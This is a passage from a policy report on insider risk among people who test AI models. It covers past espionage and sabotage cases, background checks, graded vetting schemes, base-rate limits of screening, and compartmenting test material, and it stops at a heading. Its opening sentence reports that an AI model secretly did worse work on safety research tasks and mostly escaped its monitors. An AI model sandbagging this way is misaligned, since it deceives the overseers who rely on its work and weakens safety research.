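People also need to check the automated testers. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that its monitors mostly missed it. But automation, unlike counselling or blurring pictures, reduces the number of people who need to see the material, so fewer can leak it.

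## What past insider cases teach

A healthy, well-supported tester can still leak a scenario, sell a list of unpatched software flaws or falsify a score. The evidence on who does such things comes from cases of spies, saboteurs and thieves in other workplaces. Most of them seem to have joined without intending harm, which limits what hiring checks can achieve.

### Infiltrators, turncoats, recruits and the careless

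*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) compares people who betray their employer's trust with AI systems that might do the same. It sorts human cases partly by whether the person meant to do something harmful, whether an outsider was behind it, and whether the inclination came before or after the person joined.

An infiltrator takes a job to do harm. One might apply to a data vendor hoping to reach a model without safeguards, or join a small expert panel to score a dangerous model as harmless. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside the US Defense Intelligence Agency, may have been an infiltrator. Shaw and Sellers write in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* that Cuban intelligence may have recruited her when she was a student in Madrid.

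Other people join honestly and turn against their employer later. A contractor who feels cheated over pay could leak the test questions and ruin the test. A tester who thinks managers are hiding a dangerous result might take it to a journalist, and the hazardous details could become public too.

Outsiders recruit or coerce some insiders. A foreign intelligence officer might pay a cyber specialist for the flaws a model has found, or threaten the specialist's family. Martin and Mercer think insiders who work for a capable outside power, such as a hostile state, can do the most harm. Their colleagues may never hear of the approach. MITRE's *Economic Espionage* describes an experiment in which the research organisation sent employees three increasingly blatant recruitment messages, modelled on real ones from foreign adversaries. Employees reported no more than 39% of them. Failing to report a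 message is far from accepting an offer, but it leaves the employer unaware of the attempt.

Careless insiders intend no harm. A biologist might paste a secret scenario into an ordinary chatbot to fix its grammar, or discuss it with a friend from graduate school who seems trustworthy.

Real people don't always fit one of these descriptions. John Reece Roth, a physics professor in Tennessee, let graduate students from China and Iran work on drone research for the US Air Force, although the contract barred foreign nationals and he had been warned. He apparently wanted promising students on the project. He was sentenced to four years in prison. An AI laboratory could easily employ someone like him, who thinks a security rule doesn't apply because it is silly.

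### Three collections of cases

In 2013, the British government published a study of over 120 insider incidents in British industry and the public sector. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which took over from the body that ran the study, still relies on it. Tucker's *Employees asset or threat* summarises the results. Most incidents involved disclosing sensitive information or corrupting an internal process. Money was the most common motive, followed by ideology, a desire for recognition, loyalty to friends, family or country, and revenge.

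Contractors accounted for 7% of the incidents, but this doesn't show that they were safer than permanent staff, because they may also have made up 7% of the workforce. Graduates were involved more often than non-graduates, but that may likewise reflect how many graduates were employed, so it is weak evidence that a team of PhD biologists poses a higher risk. Tucker points out that most 40-year-old male graduates working in security pose no threat, although they closely match the profile.

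The US defence department has kept a database of American spies for over 30 years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyses 209 of them. Most were convicted, but the 209 also include people who defected, died before trial or made a plea bargain, provided there was clear evidence against them. Herbig worked mainly from press reports, court papers and books, so personal details are often missing.

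Of the 67 who began spying after 1990, 59% volunteered and 41% were recruited. Foreign intelligence services recruited 16 of the 27 recruits, and friends or relatives recruited the other 11. Money was a motive for 28% of the 67 and divided loyalties for 22%, and two-thirds received no payment. A threat to the spy or their family seems to have prompted the spying in only two of all 209 cases.

Among spies in the database, 37% of those who began before 1980 spied for five years or more, compared with 18% of those who began after 1990. Herbig finds this decline heartening, but the most successful recent spies may still be at work, and the database can't include them until they are caught. Several of the earlier spies it now includes came to light only after 2008.

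*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) widened the department's research beyond espionage to other publicly known cases of people removing its resources. This broader range of cases is closer to what an AI company worries about, since a tester who takes a model may not intend it for a foreign government.

Carnegie Mellon University has the largest collection of insider cases. Its researchers began in 2001 with a single study for the US Secret Service, and had collected over 3,000 incidents by the time the Software Engineering Institute published its *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*. An earlier version of the collection held more than 700 cases of sabotage, fraud, theft and espionage. *Appendix D. Insider Threat Database Structure*, by the university's CERT security researchers, explains that an American court had found the insider guilty in every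 one of those cases.

A conviction is good evidence that the person did it, but convictions are a poor way to find typical cases. The employer has to notice the harm and report it, and prosecutors have to win. This leaves out most careless people and most thieves whose employers would rather avoid the publicity. Schneier (2005), in *Insider Threats*, made a similar complaint about an early study of people who attacked their employers' computer systems. Most of the attackers were caught, but he found this unimpressive because the researchers could only study attacks that somebody had noticed. A copied file is much harder to notice than a crashed network, and a false score from an expert panel might be harder to notice than either.

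### How many meant harm when they were hired

The British study comes closest to an answer. NPSA reports that 76% of the cases were self-initiated, meaning that people saw an opportunity after they started the job, and 6% were deliberate infiltration. In a collection of just over 120 cases, 6% is seven or eight people. NPSA doesn't explain the other 18%. Outsiders probably recruited many of these people after they joined, but even if all of them had planned harm from the beginning, infiltrators would make up less than a quarter of the cases.

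NPSA's *Ongoing Personnel Security* (2014) restates that finding, reporting that three-quarters of the insider acts were by people who had no malicious intent when they joined. Many had been in the organisation for some years. Martin and Mercer likewise conclude that most known offenders turned after joining.

The American espionage figures are consistent with this pattern but don't prove it. Someone who volunteers to spy may have taken the job for that purpose, so the split between volunteers and recruits doesn't show what they intended when hired. Their ages are more suggestive, since half of those who began spying after 1990 were at least 40, and most people that age have been working for many years.

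So a check that perfectly detected harmful intent on the first day would have prevented between 6% and 24% of the British cases. That range may not apply directly to AI testers, for several reasons.

Hiring checks presumably kept some infiltrators out, and those people can't appear in a study of insiders. Glenn Shriver, an American, took $70,000 from Chinese intelligence officers and applied to the CIA, which never employed him. If employers dropped these checks because few infiltrators get in, more might. Infiltrators trained by a foreign government may also be better at escaping notice than angry employees are.

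Checks can also find warning signs in people who don't yet intend any harm. Shaw and Sellers cite an early study in which 30% of those who attacked computer systems had significant earlier violations, including arrests for violence, drugs or fraud, but the other 70% had none. The British researchers linked insider acts to poor screening before employment, but also to poor management, auditing and security culture.

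The length of the job matters most for AI testing. If one applicant in 10,000 is an infiltrator and two honest employees in 10,000 turn against their employer each year, those who turn will outnumber the infiltrators by 20 to one over ten years. On a two-week contract, the infiltrators will outnumber those who turn by 13 to one. These rates are invented, but the same reasoning holds for any plausible ones. The British cases mostly involved permanent staff, so their 6% share of infiltrators is probably too low for a chemist hired for a week or a stranger who enters a bug bounty. Checks before access may be most of the protection an employer can get with such short-term testers, while what happens after hiring matters more for a salaried red-teamer who stays for years.

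### The critical path

Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers propose a "critical path" to explain how insiders become offenders, with four elements that tend to build on one another.

1. Personal predispositions come first. They include a psychiatric or medical condition that affects judgment, trouble getting along with people, a history of breaking rules, and ties to people with hostile interests.
2. Stress then puts pressure on these weak points. It might come from debt, a bereavement or a bad performance review.
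3. The strain shows in concerning behaviour, such as arguments with colleagues, security violations or unreported foreign travel.
4. The organisation responds badly. Managers may ignore the behaviour, or they may humiliate the person or dismiss them without thinking about what they might do next.

Chelsea Manning, an Army analyst, gave WikiLeaks a huge number of classified documents in 2010. She had a long history of psychological difficulties and connections with hackers. Her family had broken up, and she had lost jobs and struggled in the Army. She then posted a video of the inside of a secure facility on YouTube and reacted violently to criticism of her performance. The Army had ignored advice not to deploy her. After the violent episode, it took away her weapon and planned to discharge her, but it did not remove her access to the documents.

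Each element in this account makes the next one more dangerous, and the last is the one an employer controls. Shaw and Sellers also describe a chief information officer who lost his job for spying on executives' messages. Several years later he hacked the company and blamed the rude and humiliating way its security staff had treated him, though this may have been an excuse. Shaw and Sellers report that in one study, dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of the sabotage of critical computer systems, so a company should at least close a departing tester's accounts before a final meeting that might anger them.

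People can leave the path the model describes. A good manager or a change of luck can help someone who has every risk factor. Shaw's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* later added the "crime scripts" that accompany the act, which colleagues can also notice. In 31% of insider attacks on banks and other financial firms, other people had specific information about the insider's plans.

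The model is much weaker at predicting who will do harm. The evidence comes almost entirely from offenders, and studies rarely include a comparison group of people with the same traits who did nothing wrong. Shaw and Sellers report, for example, that 92% of the insiders in a 2010 study had at least one negative experience at work, such as a poor review, a stressful environment or interpersonal problems, before they gave secrets to a foreign government. Most people who have worked anywhere for a few years could list one of those, so an employer can learn almost nothing from the 92% figure without the same figure for loyal colleagues.

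The evidence on alcohol is also hard to interpret, because spying may have caused some of the drinking. Of 24 convicted American spies, 20 had some difficulty with drink, and nine of them drank more while they were spying.

Even a real difference between offenders and other employees can be of little practical use. About 80% of the offenders in the 2010 study had already drawn attention through lateness, absences, arguments or security violations. Suppose five people in a workforce of 10,000 will eventually do serious harm, and 10% of the rest also draw attention in these ways. The employer will have about 1,000 people to look into, four of whom will do serious harm. NPSA warns that no single indicator is likely to identify an insider reliably, and that even a cluster of indicators may have an innocent explanation.

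Shaw and Sellers concede much of this. They call the science of judging security risks still "in its infancy", and say that only a small minority of people with these predispositions ever do harm. The evidence they cite for the order of events is an unpublished manuscript, and they list that order as a hypothesis that researchers could test. Yet they also assert that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts", which nobody could establish by studying offenders alone. The claim also risks becoming true by definition if investigators always look for something abnormal once they have a culprit.

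The critical path fits AI testers particularly poorly. Shaw and Sellers would count earlier contact with risky groups as a predisposition even when a person's profession explains it. Many good cyber specialists learned their trade among hackers, and a biodefence expert may have met weapons scientists from several countries. A company that scored applicants this way would give low scores to the people best qualified for the work. The path is more useful for deciding how to treat a tester who is already in trouble, provided the response doesn't lead others to hide their troubles.

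### The anthrax letters

The case most relevant to biological testing, the 2001 anthrax attacks, never reached a court. In September and October of that year, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

The FBI first spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a former Army scientist whom the attorney general publicly called a "person of interest" in the 2001 anthrax letters case. Hatfill had nothing to do with the letters, and in 2008 the government agreed to pay him a settlement worth about $5.8 million. By then investigators had turned to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's laboratory in Maryland since 1980 and had helped the FBI examine the evidence. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, when prosecutors were preparing to charge him. The Justice Department concluded that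 he had acted alone and closed the case in 2010.

Part of the case against Ivins was genetic. The anthrax in the letters contained a few distinctive mutations. Investigators collected more than 1,000 samples from laboratories and found that only eight had four of these mutations. They traced all eight to a flask in his charge. The rest of the evidence was circumstantial. Ivins had worked unusual hours alone in the laboratory shortly before the mailings and couldn't explain them well. His vaccine programme was in trouble, and an attack would make it look more important. The department also accused him of giving investigators a misleading sample.

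A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the laboratory work in 2011. It found the genetic evidence consistent with the flask being the source but less conclusive than the Justice Department had claimed. The same mutations might have arisen separately in another culture, and the investigators hadn't done enough to rule that out. The committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. It didn't assess the rest of the evidence or give an opinion on whether Ivins was guilty.

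Even a perfect match would have identified only a flask, not a person, because other scientists also had access to its contents. An AI company could similarly struggle to identify the leaker if a secret scenario got out and a dozen testers had read it.

A separate panel of psychiatrists and other experts studied Ivins's medical records and concluded that he had a long history of mental disturbance when the Army hired him. This would have disqualified him from a security clearance had anyone known about it. The government did tighten the rules for people who work with dangerous pathogens, but the panel's finding seems to give only limited support for stricter hiring checks. The panel was examining a man whom the FBI had already named as the killer, and it couldn't say how many other scientists with troubled histories had spent 20 years making vaccines without hurting anyone. Ivins had also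 worked in the laboratory for two decades before the attack, so even if he was guilty, he is unlikely to have been planning it when he was hired.

### A Google engineer

The AI industry's best-known case is about commercial secrets. Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, worked on the data centres that train its AI models. According to prosecutors, he began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. A few weeks later, a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own AI company in China while still working for Google. In the indictment, prosecutors alleged that he took more than 1,000 files about Google's chips and the software that makes them work together. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

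Ding appears to have become an insider threat only after Google hired him. He had worked there for about three years before the copying began, and there is no public sign that he had planned it when he applied. A colleague helped him by making it look as though he was in his American office when he was in China, perhaps thinking it a harmless favour.

Dark Reading's *Data Security* reports that in more than 70% of intellectual-property theft cases, insiders take the material within 30 days of announcing their resignation. Ding only partly fits this pattern. He copied some files in the month before he resigned in December 2023, but he had taken most of them between seven and 19 months earlier, so a company that checked only the last month of departing employees' activity would have missed most of the theft.

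Google noticed the December copying and questioned him. He said he had wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Later that month, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor event in Beijing as the head of his company. It went back through its network records only after that, and found the earlier year of copying, which it might otherwise never have discovered.

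A tester might be able to leak a result without copying anything. Ding took technical documents that were too long to memorise, and moving them left records. But the most dangerous result of an evaluation could be a single sentence about what a model can do, and a virologist who tested the model could repeat it to the wrong person without leaving a trace on any network.

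## Background checks and graded vetting

Because a virologist can leak a result from memory, a company has to decide before the test begins whether to trust her. A background check is fairly good at establishing facts about her, such as whether she has the doctorate she claims, but much worse at predicting whether she will leak a scenario.

### From identity to rechecks

A background check starts with confirming the applicant's identity, because an accurate report on the wrong person is worthless. The employer compares the applicant's face with an official document, and the details on the document with independent records. Identity is hardest to confirm for people who work from home. In 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that sells security training, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer. He had used a stolen American identity and passed a background check and four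 video interviews. A company that sends hazardous material to biologists' homes should have someone it trusts meet each of them in person.

The employer then confirms the applicant's credentials with universities and previous employers, using contact details it has looked up itself. In a hazardous evaluation, this protects the accuracy of the results as well as sensitive information, because someone who has invented a career in toxicology can't tell whether a model's plan would work. This is also a good time to ask about conflicts of interest, since a chemist who owns shares in the company whose model he is scoring has a reason to bias the score.

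A criminal record check is less thorough than it sounds. American companies usually pay a screening firm to search court records, which are scattered across states and counties, and the firm may attach one person's conviction to someone else with the same name. Many insiders have no criminal record, as the early study of computer attackers showed. The employer must also decide which offences matter. Stealing a former employer's files obviously does, while a cannabis conviction from 20 years ago probably doesn't.

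Sanctions lists name people and organisations that companies must not deal with. Searching them takes seconds, although common names produce false matches that someone has to check against birth dates and addresses. The search keeps the company within the law, but a spy is very unlikely to apply under a listed name.

A financial check looks for debts that make someone easier to bribe and wealth that their salary can't explain. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union, paid $540,000 in cash for a house while earning less than $70,000 a year. But most of the recent American spies in Herbig's database were not paid, so clean finances are only mildly reassuring. Debt is also common among honest young scientists.

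Referees chosen by the applicant usually praise them, so investigators learn more by asking about particular events, such as whether the applicant followed the safety rules or shared data they had promised to keep private. Investigators should also ask each referee who else knows the applicant well. The applicant can then explain gaps and contradictions in an interview. The interviewer should ask every applicant the same questions, because an unstructured conversation about whether someone seems trustworthy leaves plenty of room for prejudice.

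Someone has to decide whether to approve each applicant, preferably using criteria written before any applications arrive. American officials who grant security clearances use 13 guidelines, known as SEAD-4, covering subjects such as money, alcohol, criminal conduct, foreign influence and the handling of protected information. Each guideline lists reasons for concern and circumstances that reduce it. For example, debt after a medical emergency counts for less if the person has dealt with it responsibly. An AI company could fit its own version on two pages. The company should also let applicants respond to any concern before it refuses them.

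Rechecks matter because most known insiders seem to have turned against their employers after they joined. If checks are 18 months apart and a tester gets into serious debt at a random time between them, the next check will be nine months away on average. The UK government's *IPSA Accreditation Guide* (2021), for companies whose staff hold British clearances, calls the work done between checks "aftercare". It includes monitoring, risk assessment and welfare support as well as annual forms.

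The quality of each step depends on the person who carries it out. In 2014 the US Justice Department accused USIS, a contractor that did much of the government's background checking, of submitting at least 665,000 investigations without the required quality review. USIS gave up at least $30 million in fees to settle the case. An AI company that buys the cheapest screening package may have the same problem on a smaller scale.

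### Five systems compared

Four established government systems show how these steps fit together. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fifth system, for AI companies, that sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5.

| System | Whom it covers | What it checks | Who decides | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US select-agent security risk assessment | People with access to the most dangerous pathogens and toxins | The FBI searches databases for fixed grounds for refusal, such as serious convictions, illegal drug use or links to terrorism. Laboratories with the riskiest agents also assess suitability themselves | Federal health or agriculture officials | At least every 3 years |
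| US Energy Department's Human Reliability Program | People in the most sensitive nuclear jobs | A high-level clearance, a supervisor's review, medical and psychological evaluations, drug and alcohol tests | Energy Department officials | Every year, plus random drug and alcohol tests |
| US security clearances | People who need classified information | A long questionnaire, official records and, at higher levels, interviews, all weighed under SEAD-4 | Federal agencies | Continuous automated checks of records |
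| UK clearances | People in sensitive government and contractor jobs | Identity, employment history, right to work and criminal record. Higher levels add finances and security service records, then long interviews | Government vetting staff and departments | Usually every 10 years for Security Check and 7 for Developed Vetting |
| SenL | Staff of AI companies that adopt the standard | A background questionnaire, with interviews at the top two levels | The company | Every 18 months at SenL-1 to every 13 at SenL-5 |

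The select-agent assessment checks only whether any of its grounds for refusal applies. That makes it quick and consistent, but it misses anything that isn't in a database. Its mental health criterion, for instance, covers formal findings such as commitment to an institution, so it would probably have missed Bruce Ivins's psychiatric history.

The Human Reliability Program is the strictest because a confused or drunk technician could cause a disaster with nuclear material in one shift. Few AI testers could do that. A hungover chemist will grade written plans badly, but a colleague can check the work. Random drug tests would also drive away some experts the company can't replace.

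American security clearances depend on the government's investigators and records, and a company can't obtain one for a virologist on its own. RAND, a research organisation, explains that a federal agency must sponsor the applicant, who must need classified information for official duties. A virologist who writes unclassified questions for a data vendor doesn't qualify, even if the answers are dangerous. The vendor could hire people who already hold clearances, but that would further shrink the small pool of candidates. A clearance granted for one job is also weak evidence that someone will score a model honestly in another.

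All four government systems match the depth of the check to the job, and AI companies could do the same. The *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024), from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, require agencies to grade each position's risk and sensitivity with a common tool. In Britain, Government Digital and Data's *The vetting process* sets out a baseline check for government staff and adds further checks for roles that involve more sensitive information. Nobody seems to have measured how much insider harm any of these systems prevents, so their age and official status are weaker evidence of effectiveness than they look.

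### What each SenL level adds

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit, wants AI companies to be able to withstand the best-resourced foreign intelligence operations by 2028 or 2029. Under its standard, a company assigns every position a level based on the position's access to security-critical systems and to "covered models", the models the company has decided need this protection.

| Level | What it involves |
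|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Ordinary company access. Staff sign a standard non-disclosure agreement and accept monitoring, which consists of periodic criminal record checks and account audits |
| SenL-2 | The same type of agreement and monitoring. A companion document sets out how the jobs differ from SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Investigators interview the person and their referees. Staff must give notice of travel and acknowledge that some operations need two people's approval |
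| SenL-5 | For custodians of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Staff follow special protocols, accept restrictions after they leave and work under intensive monitoring. They can enter the most secure areas unescorted, but only in pairs |

The standard shortens the interval between rechecks from 18 months at SenL-1 to 13 months at SenL-5, but gives no figures for the levels in between. The shorter interval cuts the average wait before a check finds a new problem only from nine months to six and a half. The standard also requires a recheck whenever monitoring finds something worrying or someone moves to a higher level, and this rule will probably matter more.

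SenL suits permanent staff better than visiting experts. A university professor who spends a week testing a model can hardly accept limits on second jobs, because the testing is itself a second job. The levels also depend on access to models and systems. Read literally, SenL might therefore assign the lowest level to a biologist who writes a dangerous set of test questions without access to either.

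The March 2026 version of the standard requires everyone, even at SenL-1, to complete a "Private SF-86", modelled on the questionnaire for American security clearances. The official SF-86 runs to more than 100 pages and covers relatives, homes, jobs, foreign contacts and debts. This seems excessive for an annotator on a two-week project, and it creates a new risk, because such files would be very useful to a foreign service looking for someone to bribe or threaten. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people. A company should collect only the information it needs for the person's level of access, store it separately from ordinary personnel records, and delete it when it is no longer needed.

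The task force appears to have reconsidered this rule. The later web version, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, leaves out the Private SF-86 and describes vetting for the highest levels as an active area of research. Companies could either partner with the government, which would investigate and judge staff under its existing powers, or use SenL on their own. The task force thinks a partnership would give the strongest assurance, but such a partnership may need new legal authority. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether private vetting can ever be good enough against a determined state.

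### Where testers belong

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 proposal on foreign employees at American AI laboratories, places hazardous evaluators explicitly. It has three tiers:

1. Most employees need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists.
2. People who query unreleased models, or who run CBRN or cyber evaluations, need a deeper review of their ties to certain countries, such as regular travel or continuing business there.
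3. The few who could move a model's raw weights or disable its safeguards need a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and a decision based on SEAD-4 factors such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability.

This is a form of graded vetting, and the middle tier is a sensible default for testers. But the proposal is about foreign employees, so its middle-tier checks are designed to find foreign ties. They would not reveal that an American chemist has a financial stake in the result or has invented his qualifications, so testers in that tier also need the checks on credentials, conflicts of interest and references.

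Some testers arguably belong in the top tier. A red-teamer with a helpful-only model doesn't need the power to disable its safeguards, because someone else has already done so. If they can use the model alone from home for a month, they could do much of the harm the company fears from the person who controls the safeguards. A visiting specialist who uses the same model for an afternoon, with a colleague in the room and every prompt logged, could do much less. Cyber experts who know of unpatched flaws in widely used software also need close scrutiny, at least until the maintainers fix them.

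At the other end, for an annotator who writes questions about ordinary laboratory mistakes, the company could start by checking identity, credentials, criminal record and sanctions lists. It would vet her further before giving her any material about weapons. It should not lower the grade of vetting because a contract is short, since someone can learn a dangerous result on the first day.

Deep checks can take weeks, but outside testers sometimes have only days. The SL5 standard allows provisional access during vetting if the company adds other controls. For example, a chemist whose references haven't replied could prepare scoring rules or practise on the public version of a model. Giving him the helpful-only version before the checks are finished would defeat the purpose of vetting.

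### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an AI company, its contractors and its outside evaluators total 2,000 people, two of whom intend serious harm. Suppose the company also has a very accurate check, which flags 80% of malicious people and only 5% of honest ones.

It would flag 1.6 of the two malicious people on average, and about 100 of the 1,998 honest ones. Only about 1.6% of the people it flags would be malicious. The general formula is:

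share of flagged people who are malicious = (s × p) ÷ (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the base rate of malicious people, s is the share of malicious people whom the check flags, and f is the share of honest people whom it flags. With p = 0.001, s = 0.8 and f = 0.05, the share of flagged people who are malicious is 0.0008 ÷ 0.05075, or 1.6%.

The check has some value. Before it, each person had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious. Afterwards, the chance is about 1 in 63 for someone it flagged and 1 in 4,700 for someone it cleared. But an investigator who assumes a flagged virologist is probably a spy will nearly always be wrong.

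Nobody knows how many testers are malicious, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the number. If 20 were malicious instead of two, 86% of the flags would still be false. Catching a larger share of the malicious people doesn't help much either, because a check that caught both of the original two would still flag about 100 honest people. To make half the flags correct in the original example, the company would have to cut false alarms from one in 20 honest people to about one in 1,250.

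A second check can help if it tests something different. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, about 20% of the people flagged twice would be malicious. But real checks tend to share their mistakes. Someone with large medical debts, for example, will worry both the person who reads the credit report and the interviewer who asks about money.

The US National Research Council worked through the same problem in its 2003 report *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*. It imagined 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, and assumed the polygraph was more accurate than the evidence justified. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the ten spies, 1,598 honest employees would also fail, and only one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. If examiners made the test much harder to fail, only 39 honest employees would fail, but eight of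 the ten spies would pass. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on when screening employees.

The two hypothetical workforces have the same base rate, one in 1,000. The polygraph looks worse mainly because, at the setting that catches 80% of spies, it wrongly flags 16% of honest people instead of 5%. Trusting people who pass can also be dangerous. Ames passed two polygraph tests while spying. A 1988 US federal law bars most private employers from giving the test to applicants.

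A company has a serious argument for turning away about 62 honest people for each malicious one when it fills the handful of jobs with the most dangerous access. One malicious person in such a job could help start an epidemic, and the company can choose among many good candidates. The argument is much weaker for most testing, because the company has other ways to limit what a malicious tester could do, and the 62 may include one of the few people able to tell whether a model's answer is right. Rejecting that person could make the evaluation less reliable and so increase the risk the company wants to reduce.

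For most testers, a flag should therefore lead to a careful review. If each review takes three hours, reviewing about 100 people takes about 300 hours, which a large AI company can easily staff. The reviewer should look for facts that confirm or resolve the concern, such as a document that explains a payment, because another general impression of the person would add little.

### What vetting can still do

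Base rates are much less of a problem when a check verifies facts, because false claims are more common than planned sabotage and easier to confirm. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40 of 2,000 applicants have invented a qualification. If calls to universities expose 95% of them and wrongly flag 0.5% of the others, about 80% of the flagged applicants will have invented one. This is why an employer can rely far more on a call to a university than on a judgment of character.

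Vetting can also deter people. Someone using a false identity may not apply to a company that insists on meeting every applicant, and a foreign intelligence service may choose an easier target. Nobody can count the people who stayed away, so this benefit is easy to exaggerate. Deterrence also depends on applicants knowing that the checks exist. The company can publish the steps without disclosing which answers would cause concern.

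A check can reveal problems that the company can fix. If a red-teamer has large debts because a data vendor pays her three months late, the company could make the vendor pay on time. If a biologist's brother works for a rival laboratory, the company could have her test a different model. People will disclose such things more readily if they have seen colleagues do so and keep their jobs.

### What private employers may check

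Companies and governments differ mainly in which records they may check and what they must tell the applicant. A private American employer generally can't search intelligence files or the FBI's criminal database. California, where most of the leading laboratories have their headquarters, bars most employers from asking about convictions before making a conditional offer. It also restricts the use of credit reports, except for some jobs with access to confidential information.

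California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act has caused the most argument. It applies when an employer pays an outside firm for an investigative report on someone's character, reputation or way of life. According to Just Security, the employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing and get written authorisation, and the person has a right to request a copy of the report. An employer that does the research in-house avoids only some of these duties, because it generally still has to share the public records it collects.

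Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence. He argued that a counterintelligence assessment is "not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". His concern is reasonable, because a foreign agent who reads in a report which payment aroused suspicion can help their handlers hide the next one.

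The case for disclosure is stronger than Lyons allows. If more than 98% of flagged people are honest, as in the base-rate calculation, nearly everyone who asks to see the report will be an innocent person trying to find out what went wrong. A screening firm may have confused an applicant with somebody else, and the applicant is often the only person who can prove it. Just Security suggests that Congress override the procedural rules only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. If Congress does so, it should at least give applicants an independent reviewer who can see the full report. Government vetting offers a precedent, since the Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018) sets out avenues of appeal as well as the criteria for decisions.

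### Government help since June 2026

In early June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which could give companies access to better information. It ordered defence, energy and intelligence officials to develop partnerships with willing companies within 120 days to help secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" threat intelligence, joint red-teaming exercises and help with vetting staff, so officials could carry out the order in full without providing any help with vetting.

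Just Security suggests that the government could keep its sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation on whether to give someone access. That would let companies benefit from intelligence files without seeing them, and might ease the conflict with California's law. But a virologist could lose work at every laboratory because of a recommendation whose reasons neither she nor the laboratories know. The government, which may be a customer for the models, would also gain influence over who tests them.

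The deadline passed in early October 2026, and no agency appears to have announced that it is vetting AI companies' staff. The closest public follow-up came on 8 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA) announced that it was working with AI companies against foreign threats. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) reported the agency's warning that foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting" the companies. This collaboration may be one of the partnerships that the memorandum ordered. An agency could also have begun helping companies vet staff without announcing it. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. It may be equally discreet about vetting.

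A separate agreement between the White House and six AI companies doesn't fill the gap. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, all voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments with deadlines in December and January. They cover safety teams, auditors, technical controls and board reviews, but not staff vetting.

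Meanwhile, the companies are hiring their own specialists. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic had recruited 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. Such teams can interview applicants and follow up warnings, but hiring former intelligence officers doesn't give a company their old legal powers or files. Smaller evaluators and data vendors are unlikely to match counterintelligence salaries, which Ma puts at up to $500,000, even though their testers may see some of the same material. A laboratory could vet those testers itself, or pay for an outside service shared by several companies, so that a chemist who works for three of them is vetted only once.

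The agreement with the White House will also increase the number of people to vet, because all six companies have promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. An auditor who sees unpublished test results or uses a model without safeguards is as much an insider as the testers are.

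## Limiting what any one person can see or take

A virologist or an auditor who passes every check can still turn against the company a year later. An employer can limit the damage from a single betrayal by restricting what each person can see or take. The same restrictions help when vetting has failed or when someone honest loses a laptop.

The number of people with access matters as much as their character. Suppose 2,000 people can use a restricted model, and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in during the year. The chance that at least one of them does is 86%. Better vetting that halved each person's risk would lower it only to 63%, while cutting the number of people to 50 would lower it to 5%.

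### One biology test from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model could help with a biological attack. Six biologists each write ten questions with answers. Two reviewers check them, an engineer runs the model, three graders mark its replies, and a lead scientist writes the report. The easiest arrangement is a shared folder where all 13 people can open everything. The table shows how compartmentation would change what each person sees.

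| Person | With a shared folder | With compartmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Question writer | All 60 questions and answers, the model's replies and the scores | Their own ten questions and answers |
| Reviewer | The same | 30 questions and answers, but no replies |
| Engineer | The same, plus control of the model | Control of the model. Software sends the questions, so the engineer reads one only if something breaks |
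| Grader | The same | 20 questions, with their answers and the model's replies |
| Lead scientist | The same | The same, but only in a controlled room |
| Manager who reads the report | Whatever is in the folder | The method, the scores and a general description of what the model could do |

With the shared folder, any of the 13 people could leak the whole test, but with compartmentation only the lead scientist and whoever administers the servers could easily do so. A writer who leaked their own questions would ruin a sixth of the test. Investigators would also have fewer suspects, because only four people would normally have read any one question: its writer, one reviewer, one grader and the lead scientist.

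Red-teaming is harder to divide, because a specialist who develops a catastrophic scenario with a model has to know the whole scenario. But that specialist doesn't need to see the other specialists' scenarios.

### Harmless questions and hidden answers

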